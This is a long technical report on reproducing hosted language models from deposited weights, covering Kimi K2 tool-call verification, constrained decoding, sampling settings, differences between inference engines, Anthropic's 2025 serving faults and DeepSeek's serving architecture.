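Precision is 81.96% and recall is 85.24%, which gives an F1 of 83.57%. From these percentages, we can calculate that the copy and the service both called a tool on 1,086 requests, the copy alone on 239, and the service alone on 188. Some disagreement is normal, because sampling is random and many of the conversations could reasonably be answered with or without a tool call. EvalScope gives a rough F1 pass mark of 0.73 for K2 Thinking. A copy with the repaired vLLM's score would pass even with a quarter of its tool calls unusable, so the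 check on arguments has to count separately.

The table also gives an "overall success rate" of 99.925%, or 3,997 of 4,000 requests completed. The outcomes of the first run add up to 3,997 too, so the broken copy and the repaired one were equally good by this measure. Either would have met a contract that required only completed requests.

The engineer found that the remaining errors came from the model calling tools that the current request had not declared. For example, if an image generator appeared earlier in the conversation, the model might call it again after the operator had withdrawn it. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer.

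### Constrained decoding

The Enforcer uses constrained decoding, which limits the tokens an engine may pick. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) sets out the general procedure. Before each draw, a program checks every token in the tokenizer's table to see whether adding it would keep the output within the rules. It returns a mask with a 1 for each permitted token and a 0 for each forbidden one. The engine multiplies the model's probabilities by the mask, rescales the rest so that they add up to one, and draws as usual:

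p′_j = m_j p_j / Σ_k m_k p_k,

where p_j is the model's probability for token *j* and m_j is its entry in the mask.

Suppose the port authority's assistant runs on K2 with two declared tools, `cert_lookup` and `calendar`. Earlier in the conversation it used `img_gen`, which the operator has since removed. The model has opened a tool call, and the next token will begin the tool's name. The probabilities in this example are invented.

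| Next token | Model's probability | Mask | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| img | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| cert | 0.36 | 1 | 0.90 |
| cal | 0.04 | 1 | 0.10 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Without the mask, the engine would most likely begin a call to a tool that no longer exists, but the mask limits it to the declared tools. The program then makes a new mask for each token, so after "cert" the engine can only complete `cert_lookup`. Bai and colleagues say that the Enforcer starts when the model generates the marker that opens a group of tool calls, and then makes the output follow K2's template and the arguments match the declared schema. Because it starts only then, the model can still answer without a tool.

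Other ways of applying constraints can take that freedom away. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) examines systems that make the model choose from a list of tool names. These systems eliminate malformed calls, but the answer they are most likely to remove is the one that names no tool. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes the opposite problem. If an operator requires the whole answer to be JSON, the rules can forbid the markers that open a tool call, so the model can't make one. Fireworks adds that some constraint software requires fields in a fixed order, which breaks a model that writes valid JSON in a different order. A recipient told only to "add constrained decoding" could build something that behaves quite differently from the Enforcer.

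Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a call but not that the call makes sense. If the port's employee really had asked for a picture, the mask would have turned the request into an unwanted certificate lookup. So the perfect record of Moonshot's service reflects K2 and the Enforcer working together, and doesn't show how often the weights alone would choose an undeclared tool. The vLLM run is better evidence of that, though the post doesn't report how many of the run's 318 errors were of this type.

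When the post appeared, vLLM had nothing equivalent to the Enforcer, and Moonshot's team was working with vLLM's to add it. Groq, a chip maker that also hosts models, had the same gap. In the Groq forum thread *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, a customer complained about failed calls. Groq replied that it hoped to have constrained decoding within a couple of months and that this should resolve the errors. Until then, it had changed its parser to return an error when the model tried to call a tool and failed, so that the customer's program could try again.

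### Sampling settings and the Kimi Vendor Verifier

In April 2026 Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, together with its K2.6 model. According to Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it developed the test because users kept reporting odd benchmark scores after K2 Thinking came out. Moonshot found that wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of these cases.

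The two settings involved were temperature and top-p. Top-p limits the sampler to the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to reach a given total. With top-p at 0.95 and four candidates with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, the sampler keeps the first three, which add up to 0.96, and discards the last. A long piece of reasoning may require sampling tens of thousands of tokens, so a setting that lets in slightly more unlikely tokens has many chances to cause an error.

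Moonshot now fixes temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 on its own service when the model is in reasoning mode. The service also checks that customers have sent back the model's earlier reasoning, the requirement that caused trouble for gpt-oss's hosts. Fireworks reports that the fixed settings for K2.5 differ by mode and that Moonshot's service returns an error for any other values. Fireworks uses Moonshot's values as defaults but lets customers override them, so a customer can get worse results there by changing one number.

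The sampler may not use the temperature a customer requests. According to a copy of Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2 Instruct*, Moonshot's interface for requests in Anthropic's format multiplies the requested temperature by 0.6. A request for 1.0 therefore runs at 0.6, which in the earlier two-token example would raise the likelier token's share from 73% to 84%. A recipient that moved its programs from this interface to a rebuilt copy and kept the same settings would get noticeably more random output. The deposit's manifest should therefore list the sampling settings beside the tokenizer, with separate values for each version and mode, and any conversion the service applies.

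The sampling problem did not explain everything. On one benchmark, Moonshot saw a stark contrast between its own service and another company's, and when it tested more hosts, it found that such differences were widespread. In that account, it did not say how large the gaps were. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it was grading, and it had used the earlier test to advertise its own service. The vLLM engineer's results are better evidence that the problem was real, because part of the fault was in Moonshot's own files.

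The new test has six parts.

| Check | What it does | Fault it should expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Sends requests with various settings | A host that does not enforce the required sampling settings |
| OCRBench | Reads text in images, in about five minutes | A broken image pipeline |
| MMMU Pro | Asks questions about varied images | Wrong preparation of images before they reach the model |
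| AIME 2025 | Generates very long mathematical answers | Quantization losses, and errors in the engine's stored intermediate results |
| K2VV ToolCall | Repeats the tool-call comparison | Calls at the wrong time or with invalid arguments |
| SWE-bench | Has the model fix real software projects | Faults that show only in long agent tasks |

A host must pass the first check before moving on to the others, because a wrong temperature would lower every later score and nobody could then separate its effect from that of a faulty kernel.

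Moonshot ran the full set in about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. The smallest K2 installation also uses 16 GPUs, so a recipient with only that many would have to take the model out of service for most of a day to run the set. Moonshot publishes reference scores of 91.0 on OCRBench, 98.4 on AIME 2025 and 78.8 on MMMU Pro, each with the settings that produced it. The AIME score averages 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, and chance alone would move it by only about 0.4 points. However, the problems are easy enough for the model that a slightly damaged copy might also solve nearly all of them.

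Outsiders cannot run the whole test. Moonshot did not release the SWE-bench part because it depends on a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can execute code. Fireworks says that Moonshot also uses its own harness for that benchmark, which accounts for some of the difference between the published score and what others measure through the service. Fireworks also says that the tool-call check runs only with reasoning switched off. Most agents use reasoning and tools together, and Fireworks saw continuing instability in K2.5 when both were on.

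Fireworks nevertheless reports that it matched Moonshot's service across the test. This is a host's claim about its own product, but it suggests that a skilled outsider can match the developer's service if the developer is willing to answer questions. A failed test gives limited help in deciding what to ask. Wu and colleagues note that their own method can show from a hosted model's text that the model departs from the reference, but not which component changed. A low tool-call score could come from the template, the parser, the identifiers or the absence of an Enforcer, and the vLLM engineer had to separate these causes by experiment.

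### A deposit copied from the repository

If an escrow holder had copied K2's published repository on the day of the engineer's first run, the copy would have included the correct weights but a template and tokenizer configuration that did not work with vLLM. Moonshot had already repaired these files more than once. A copy of the model card kept by FriendliAI, another hosting company, records a template fault that broke conversations with several tool calls and that Moonshot fixed on 15 July 2025. Three days later Moonshot changed the template again and replaced the default system prompt. The changelog in Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5* records similar repairs in January 2026, when Moonshot corrected a wrong special token in the template and removed the default system prompt because it confused users. A deposit made at release would have preserved these mistakes.

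Technical documents would not have settled every doubt, because the K2 technical report and the tool-calling guide spell the marker that opens a group of tool calls differently ("call" and "calls"). vLLM's *kimi_k2_tool_parser* uses the guide's spelling. An engineer who rebuilt the template from the report would put ordinary text in place of the single reserved token that K2 uses.

The repository would also have lacked the parts that existed only inside Moonshot's service, including the renaming of identifiers and the Enforcer. Fireworks found another while serving K2.5, when some requests that needed a tool ended while the model was still reasoning. It asked Moonshot about this and then stopped its engine from generating the end-of-answer token during reasoning. Fireworks notes that Moonshot's service has a similar rule.

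None of this would be hard to rebuild. Renaming identifiers takes a few lines of code, and Bai and colleagues publicly describe the Enforcer's purpose and say that an open-source library inspired it. It is harder to find out that something is missing. The engineer knew that the first run was wrong because Moonshot had published its own results, and could then ask Moonshot's staff why. Without those results or the staff's help, an engineer might have concluded from 218 calls in 4,000 requests that the model seldom uses tools, and from 318 invalid calls that it is error-prone. A depositor acting in good faith could also easily leave out such steps, since its engineers may think of them as part of the website rather than the model.

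As with the port's certificate exchange, recorded examples would reveal the missing steps only if the recording began early enough. A copy of the service that doesn't rename old tool-call identifiers could fail on a conversation saved as the customer sent it, but would pass on the same conversation saved as the tokens that reached the model, because the identifiers would already be in K2's format. A deposit needs both recordings so that the recipient can compare them and see what the service did in between.

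## The same weights in six inference engines

Most of Kimi K2's failures on vLLM came from the text sent to the model or the handling of its replies, so they don't show whether an engine changes a model's answers when the prompt, weights and chip stay the same. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested this in *The Silent Hyperparameter* at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. They ran five open-weight models of 4 to 30 billion parameters in five popular engines and compared the results with those from transformers, Hugging Face's general-purpose model library.

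The researchers tried to keep everything but the engine the same. Each engine ran the weights in FP16, a 16-bit number format, on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU and handled one request at a time. The researchers applied the model's own chat template to each prompt before sending it, so that no engine would apply its own version. They set the temperature to zero, which makes the sampler always take the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), and repeated every run with twelve random seeds.

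Of the five models, the largest gaps were in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's much larger R1 (the "distill" below). The table gives both models' scores on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, and the share of adversarial prompts from the JailbreakBench collection that got a harmful answer out of the distill.

| Engine | Llama 3.1 8B, maths (%) | Distill, maths (%) | Distill, successful attacks (%) |
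|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 84.23 | 78.47 | 48.9 |
| llama.cpp | 84.15 | 78.24 | 48.2 |
| LMDeploy | 84.53 | 73.54 | 47.3 |
| Ollama | 74.30 | 61.87 | 42.9 |
| SGLang | 84.23 | 78.24 | 47.1 |
| vLLM | 83.85 | 78.32 | 51.8 |

The distill's maths score varied by 16.6 points between engines and Llama's by about 10. The distill's vulnerability to attack varied by 8.9 points, while 2% of the attacks succeeded against Llama in every engine.

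On Ollama, the distill gave a different final answer from the reference on over 360 of the 1,319 problems, or 27%. The score changed by less than that because some of these changes turned wrong answers into right ones or into other wrong ones.

### How the order of addition changes an answer

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. FP16 keeps 11 significant binary digits, which means that between 2,048 and 4,096 it can store only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which rounds back to 2,048, and adding a second 1 does the same. Adding the two 1s together first avoids the loss:

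(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050.

Many kernels keep the running total in a more precise 32-bit format, which makes the error smaller but does not remove it.

Each number that comes out of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products, often thousands. A kernel divides each sum among the chip's parallel units and then combines the partial totals, so the order of addition depends on how it divides the work. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that kernels divide the work according to the size of their input, which depends on how many requests the engine is processing together. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that a prompt can produce different text when it shares a batch than when it runs alone, even at temperature zero. Pape and colleagues avoided this by running one request at a time.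 When they ran four at a time, vLLM's and SGLang's scores changed slightly.

Results also depend on the chip. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), NVIDIA's standard matrix library, cuBLAS, selects a kernel by chip generation and matrix shape. One device will usually repeat its results, but two generations may use different kernels. Their matrix units also round differently internally, in ways that NVIDIA does not officially document. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that results can also change with the number of GPUs that share a model.

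Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, tested greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Accuracy varied between combinations when the engine computed in 16-bit formats but hardly varied in 32-bit. Few large services are likely to use 32-bit weights, because they take twice the memory of 16-bit ones.

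Most rounding differences have no visible effect. But when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can reverse their order and change which one the sampler picks. The model generates every later token from a context that includes the changed one, so the two texts can become very different.

Suppose that rounding reverses one choice in 10,000. (This rate is invented.) The chance of at least one reversal in an answer of *n* tokens is

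1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n,

which is about 5% for 500 tokens and 63% for 10,000. Reasoning models write long answers, and both Pape and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues found that their results varied more.

### Hidden defaults and numerical drift

Rounding explains little of the large gaps in the table. Pape and colleagues looked for the causes by changing one feature of an engine at a time and running the maths problems again. These are the changes in score, in percentage points:

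| Change | Engine | Llama 3.1 8B | Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an extra start token | Ollama | +8.34 | +7.35 |
| Remove an extra start token | LMDeploy | Does not apply | +4.70 |
| Switch off the repetition penalty | Ollama | +1.67 | +11.67 |
| Switch off prefix caching | Ollama | −1.06 | −0.47 |
| Switch off prefix caching | vLLM | +0.46 | 0.00 |
| Break ties as PyTorch does | LMDeploy | −0.45 | +0.06 |

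The first three rows concern defaults that an engineer can correct. Ollama added a start token, which marks the beginning of a text, to the front of every prompt, even in a mode meant to pass the prompt through unchanged. LMDeploy did so only for the distill. The researchers' prompts already followed each model's template, so the model probably received the token twice. Once they removed the extra token, LMDeploy's score rose to 78.24, the same as llama.cpp's and SGLang's.

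Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default. The penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, usually by dividing positive scores by the penalty. Suppose the right digit scores 10.0 and a wrong one 9.5, and only the right digit has appeared before. The penalty reduces 10.0 to about 9.1, so the sampler picks the wrong digit. A maths solution has to repeat numbers from the question, which may be why the distill lost so much. Qwen3 4B, another of the five models, scored the same with or without the penalty.

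For the distill, the two corrections for Ollama add up to 19.0 points, more than the whole gap of 16.6, so their effects must overlap. Pape and colleagues did not report a run with both corrections. They conclude that the defaults explain the most extreme gaps, which is very likely right, but they have not shown that a corrected Ollama matches the reference.

The other three rows concern numerical drift. With prefix caching, an engine stores its intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuses them for later prompts that start the same way. Processing a prompt in pieces changes the order of the additions. The last row concerns exact ties between two tokens' scores, which are common enough in FP16 to matter. PyTorch takes the lower-numbered token, while LMDeploy's kernel took whichever its parallel threads happened to reach first.

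These features changed scores on the maths problems by about a point at most. Two of them changed the distill's score on GPQA, the graduate science test, by 3.5 points, or 7 of the 198 questions. Pape and colleagues compared the engines layer by layer and found no faulty layer, only small differences that grew as the calculation went on. Drift therefore differs from a compiler fault, which can make one operation return a wrong result.

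A depositor can write down a default, and a recipient can copy it exactly. Drift is harder to handle because it comes from the optimisations that make a busy service affordable. Pape and colleagues consider drift impractical to remove completely.

### How far the result reaches

Ollama accounts for most of the headline figure. Excluding Ollama reduces the distill's range on the maths problems from 16.6 points to 4.9, and also removing LMDeploy's extra token would reduce it to 0.2. Llama's range falls from 10.2 points to 0.7 without Ollama. In six of the study's 20 model-benchmark pairings, all six engines scored within a point of one another.

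Ollama runs on llama.cpp, which scored within a quarter of a point of the reference for both models. Whatever Ollama adds to llama.cpp lowered the distill's score by 16 points.

Harder tests separated the engines more. On GPQA, Qwen3 30B scored 45.5% in both transformers and Ollama, the highest score, and 40.2% in vLLM. The gap is about 10 questions, and vLLM's own score varied from seed to seed, so the test cannot rank the engines. But it shows that a recipient could lose a few points on difficult work without making any obvious mistake.

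Pape and colleagues repeated the maths test on a different NVIDIA chip, the L40, with four requests at a time, and at a temperature of 0.7. The distill's range stayed between 16 and 17 points. But the faulty defaults were still in place each time, so these checks show that the defaults do harm under many conditions and provide little evidence about drift. The attack result has the same weakness, because the researchers did not rerun the attacks after correcting the defaults. Without Ollama, the range shrinks from 8.9 points to 4.7, and Ollama's lower figure could reflect a model that was working badly rather than a safer one.

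The models were also far smaller than a frontier model, and the numbers can't simply be scaled up. A larger model on many GPUs has more places where the order of addition can vary, but it might also predict each token with more confidence and so have fewer near-ties. Most gpt-oss endpoints nearly matched their reference, which suggests that hosts can control drift in larger models. But bad defaults can still break large models, as K2's failed tool calls on vLLM showed.

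### Two later studies

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, ran a similar comparison on three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They tested each model on six benchmarks of factual knowledge and social bias in five setups: transformers called directly, two wrappers around it, vLLM and Ollama. The effect again depended on the model. With greedy decoding, Ollama's scores differed from the reference by an average of 5.5 points for the small Llama model, but only 1 point for Google's Gemma.

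One of the wrappers, LangChain, is a toolkit for building applications around models. It used the same copy of the model in memory as the reference, but its scores for Llama differed from the reference's by 4.9 points on average, almost as much as a different engine's did. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to the way LangChain handles prompts.

Ollama loaded a different weight file from the other setups, a version from its own library converted to GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp. Conversion can introduce small numerical differences, so Ollama's results mix the effects of the engine and the file. Masoudian and colleagues reply that anyone who uses Ollama has to accept the converted file. In the CISPA study, llama.cpp also used GGUF files and stayed close to the reference, so conversion by itself probably does little harm. A recipient should still be able to trace a converted file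 back to the original weights.

Masoudian and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation between setups remains under greedy decoding. The variance of the scores was 0.00074 with greedy decoding and 0.00190 with each setup's default settings, a ratio of 39%. They warn that this ratio does not exactly separate the causes of the variation.

Even the 39% may partly reflect a default setting. vLLM matched the reference almost perfectly for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen, and the researchers attribute this to vLLM's kernels. However, their list of defaults shows that Qwen has a repetition penalty of 1.1 in the reference setup and none in vLLM, and the description of the greedy runs does not mention resetting it. If the penalty stayed on in the reference runs, the kernels may have had little to do with the gap.

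*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), a book based on the author's own experiments, gives cleaner evidence about kernels because it compares them within one engine. vLLM can compute attention with either of two kernel libraries, FlashAttention and FlashInfer. Verma ran 256 maths problems through Qwen3-8B in vLLM 0.11.0 with greedy decoding, changing only the library. The two libraries produced different text on 55% of the problems, while repeated runs with the same library differed on under 1%. For two other models, the libraries produced different text on 39% and 43% of the problems.

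Accuracy changed much less. Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% with one library and 92.6% with the other, a difference of six problems, which could easily be chance. Verma then switched prefix caching on and off for three models. Between 34% and 47% of the texts changed, but no model's average score moved by more than a point. Between 1% and 2% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar number went from wrong to right. These are one author's results on one kind of task.

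### Whether naming the engine is enough

A contract that lists "vLLM" as the engine would allow both copies that Verma compared. If it listed "llama.cpp", the recipient could use Ollama and still comply. Even an exact version number leaves the kernel library and the settings unspecified.

An unstated setting can also lower a model's score more than the wrong engine does. Masoudian and colleagues list vLLM's default output limit as 16 tokens. When Verma tested Qwen3-8B with a limit of 16, it cut off every answer, and the model scored 1.4%. With a limit of 1,024, the model scored 93.2%. Defaults can also change between versions, so the depositor should record the value of every setting, including those it never changed.

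The software should be in the deposit too, because public copies disappear. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines in January 2026, and 44 of them had received no updates to their main code for six months. They also looked at 6,098 GitHub repositories linked from 2023 to 2025 machine-learning papers that ran models locally. Of these, 460 had vanished or contained no code, and another 1,778 did not list the other software their code needed.

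Pape and colleagues recommend publishing the exact environment, for example as a container, a single file that packs a program with the libraries it needs. For a deposit, that environment would include the engine, PyTorch, the kernel libraries and NVIDIA's CUDA software. A container normally uses the host machine's GPU driver, so the deposit should include the driver separately. The recipient also needs the source code to move to newer chips.

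Verma's list of what to record for an exact replay goes further and includes the chip model and number of GPUs, how the engine divides the model among them, the state of the prefix cache, and even the other requests in the batch. Verma warns that matching all of these still does not guarantee identical text. Exact replay is also slower. In one of Verma's tests, turning off CUDA graphs, a feature that speeds up GPU work, cut throughput by 38%.

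An escrow recipient rarely needs text identical to the live service's. The parties could set the allowed difference by measuring how much the live service's own output varies, for instance with prefix caching on and off, or between two types of chip.

The recipient can check a rebuilt copy by feeding it the recorded tokens and comparing the scores at each position. This is more reliable than comparing finished answers, where one changed token near the start can make the rest look wrong. Pape and colleagues found that, up to the first changed token, most engines gave the chosen token nearly the same probability as the reference, typically within 1%. A larger gap in a rebuilt copy would suggest a wrong setting or a faulty kernel.

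## Serving a model at scale: Anthropic's 2025 faults and DeepSeek's system

The engine comparisons used small models, each on a single GPU, but a frontier model is too large for one chip. Anthropic, for example, divides each Claude model among tens of chips or more. The software that coordinates these chips must serve many users at once. It can introduce new errors, and it largely determines the speed and cost of answers. Anthropic has published a detailed account of faults in its serving software, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its weights, has described how it serves its models quickly and cheaply.

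### Three faults in one month

Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Each needs its own optimisations, but Anthropic wants customers to get equally good answers from all three. In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in its infrastructure.

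| Fault | Models | Where | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own API, Amazon's cloud and, very rarely, Google's | 5 August to mid-September |
| Wrong tokens got high probabilities | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | TPUs behind Anthropic's API | 25 August to 2 September |
| The sampler lost the likeliest token | Haiku 3.5, perhaps Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | TPUs behind Anthropic's API | Late August to 12 September |

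On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, raised that share, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", meaning that a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

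Anthropic does not explain why those servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests. But the case shows that one model can have two server configurations at once. A recipient would need both configurations and the rule for choosing between them.

The fault in the second row of the table came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. Anthropic reversed the change and now tests for unexpected characters before it deploys new software.

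### How a workaround hid a compiler fault

The sampler fault took longer to understand. XLA, the compiler for TPUs, translates programs into instructions for those chips. Anthropic's sampler has to find the most likely tokens, but the probabilities are spread over many chips, so sorting them all is slow. Anthropic instead used an approximate top-k operation, which finds the *k* most likely tokens faster but can make mistakes among the least likely of them.

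In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the sampler sometimes dropped the most likely token even at a temperature of zero. This happened because two steps that should have agreed on the most likely token used different precisions. Claude's code computed the probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit format, but TPUs do this arithmetic natively in 32 bits. The XLA compiler therefore converted some operations to 32 bits for speed, which a default setting allows.

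A simplified example (not Anthropic's code) shows how a token can vanish this way. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 0.5 and 1 it can store only multiples of 1/256. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.502, BF16 rounds it up to 129/256, or about 0.5039. One step records the rounded value as the highest probability. The next step works in 32 bits and keeps only tokens with at least that probability, so it discards the most likely token, whose 32-bit probability is still 0.502.

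The engineers added a workaround in December. In August 2025 they found the cause, rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been accidentally hiding a separate fault in the approximate top-k operation, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

The fault was hard to catch because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate operation with an exact one, which had become much more efficient, and moved some additional operations to 32-bit precision.

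A recipient who tidied the code in a deposit could easily repeat this mistake. A workaround with no explanation looks unnecessary, so the deposit should include the reason for each one, the list of known faults, and the exact compiler with its settings. Corrections can also make reference outputs out of date. Anthropic warns that the exact operation may slightly change which tokens pass the top-p limit, so a recording from July 2025 would not quite match a correct copy from October.

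### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, then gives it to a small group of users before everyone else. These checks did not reveal the faults. Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they struggled to reproduce the failures.

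Random variation in benchmark scores can also hide a small fault, as in OpenAI's tests for gpt-oss. A fault that ruins 0.8% of answers lowers a score by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points on a 1,000-question benchmark where the model normally scores 80%. A benchmark run on a separate test server might also bypass the faulty routing. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

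Smaller, more exact tests might have helped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck that there seemed to be no unit tests, which compare the output of one small piece of code with a known right answer. An automatic test could have compared the approximate operation's results with those of an exact sort, but it might have missed the fault unless it ran with the same batch sizes and surrounding operations as the live service.

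User reports led Anthropic to investigate, but only in late August, even though it had millions of users. A ministry that sends 2,000 requests a day would get 16 bad answers a day from a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, and its staff would probably attribute them to the model. They would also not know how well the live service used to answer unless somebody had recorded it.

The faults followed changes that Anthropic made to a running system. A recipient has an advantage because it can leave its software unchanged and needs only one kind of chip. But the first installation on its own machines is a bigger change than any Anthropic made in August. Because two of the faults occurred only on TPUs, the reference outputs should come from the kind of chip that the deposited software runs on.

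### Expert parallelism

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are mixture-of-experts models with 256 experts in each layer, of which the router picks eight for each token. DeepSeek's *Day 6*, an overview of the system that served both models in early 2025, explains why this design needs a very large batch. A chip has to read an expert's weights from memory before it can use them, and the reading takes equally long for one token or a few hundred. If the chips process *B* tokens together, each expert receives on average

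B × 8 / 256 = B / 32 tokens.

Suppose one server, or node, with eight GPUs is generating answers for 512 users, 64 on each GPU. Each step produces one token per user, so each expert gets 16 tokens. If 144 GPUs pool their work, still with 64 users each, the batch is 9,216 tokens and each expert gets 288. The GPUs then spend more of their time calculating and less reading weights.

Expert parallelism makes this pooling possible. Each GPU holds a few experts, and the system sends each token to the GPUs holding the experts the router chose for it, then collects the results. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) contrasts this with tensor parallelism, in which the GPUs must exchange intermediate results during the calculation. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) finds that distributing experts over many chips allows batches large enough to make the experts about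 as efficient as ordinary layers.

To generate answers, DeepSeek uses 144 GPUs in 18 nodes, with two experts on each GPU. This gives 288 places for 256 experts, and the 32 spare places hold duplicates that help spread the work when some experts are busier than others. The arrangement creates a lot of traffic between nodes. To hide the delay, DeepSeek splits each batch in half, so that the chips calculate on one half while the data for the other is in transit. For its later V4 models, DeepSeek combined the calculation and the traffic in a single kernel. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives a speedup of 1.50 to 1.73 times over a strong version without the combined kernel.

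### Prefill, decode and the prompt cache

For each request, an engine processes the whole prompt at once, which is called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which is called decode. If the same machines did both, a long prompt could delay answers already being generated, so DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate machines. A prefill unit has 4 nodes, with nine experts on each GPU, and a decode unit has the 18 nodes described above.

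Prefill computes a key and a value for each prompt token in each layer. These form the KV cache, which the engine sends to the decode machines. DeepSeek also stores the cache on disk for prefix caching, which lets later requests that begin with the same tokens reuse it. Agents benefit most, because every tool call sends the whole conversation back to the model with a little added at the end.

DeepSeek reported that users sent 608 billion input tokens in the 24 hours from noon Beijing time on 27 February 2025, and that the system found 342 billion of them (56.3%) in its on-disk cache. According to the technical report for a newer model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the service now keeps the main part of the cache for at least 72 hours.

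### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding avoids running the full model once for every token. A small draft model quickly guesses the next few tokens. The full model then checks all the guesses in a single run, much as it would process a prompt. It keeps the guesses that come before the first rejection.

The rule for accepting a guess preserves the full model's probabilities. If the draft model gives token *x* a probability of q(x) and the full model gives it p(x), the engine accepts the guess with probability

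min(1, p(x) / q(x)).

Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are possible. The draft model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the full model gives A 0.4 and B 0.6. The draft model proposes A half the time, and the engine accepts it with probability 0.8, so A is the output 40% of the time. The draft model proposes B the other half of the time, and the engine always accepts it. In the remaining 10% of cases, the engine rejects A and picks a token to which the draft model gave too low a probability, which can only be B. B is therefore the output 60% of the time, and both probabilities match the full model's.

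DeepSeek's current version, DSpark, guesses up to five tokens, while its previous method guessed one. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare the two in *DSpark*. At the same total output, each user of V4-Flash got text 60% to 85% faster, and each user of the larger V4-Pro 57% to 78% faster. These measurements come from live traffic, which makes them more convincing than a laboratory test, though DeepSeek was measuring its own product. The benefit depends on the text. In tests with a small Qwen model, an average round produced 5.6 tokens on mathematics but 3.5 in open-ended chat.

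The draft model has its own weights, which DeepSeek trained separately and published as separate files. A deposit that contains "the model's weights" could lack them, just as it could lack the weights of a safety classifier.

### Published throughput

DeepSeek reports that each node of eight H800 GPUs processed about 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill, or generated about 14,800 output tokens per second in decode. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how outsiders came close to these figures with the open-source engine SGLang ten weeks after DeepSeek began releasing its libraries. Two later LMSYS accounts, *Together with SGLang* (2025) and *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), cover the H20, a much slower chip that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market under US export rules.

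| Source | Model and chip | Input tokens per second per node | Output tokens per second per node | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 and R1, H800 | 73,700 | 14,800 | Live traffic over 24 hours, cached input included |
| LMSYS, May 2025 | DeepSeek's model, H100 | 52,300 | 22,300 | 12 nodes, prompts of 2,000 tokens |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | R1, H20 with 96 GB | 16,500 | 5,700 | Prompts of 4,096 tokens |
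| LMSYS, August 2026 | V4-Pro, H20 with 141 GB | 8,450 | 4,670 | Separate settings for prefill and decode |

The rows are hard to compare. If 56.3% of DeepSeek's input came from the cache, its prefill machines computed only about 32,000 new tokens per second per node. Its decode machines also had an average of 4,989 tokens of context for each output token, more than the prompts in the H100 test. SGLang's higher output figure therefore does not show that it was faster.

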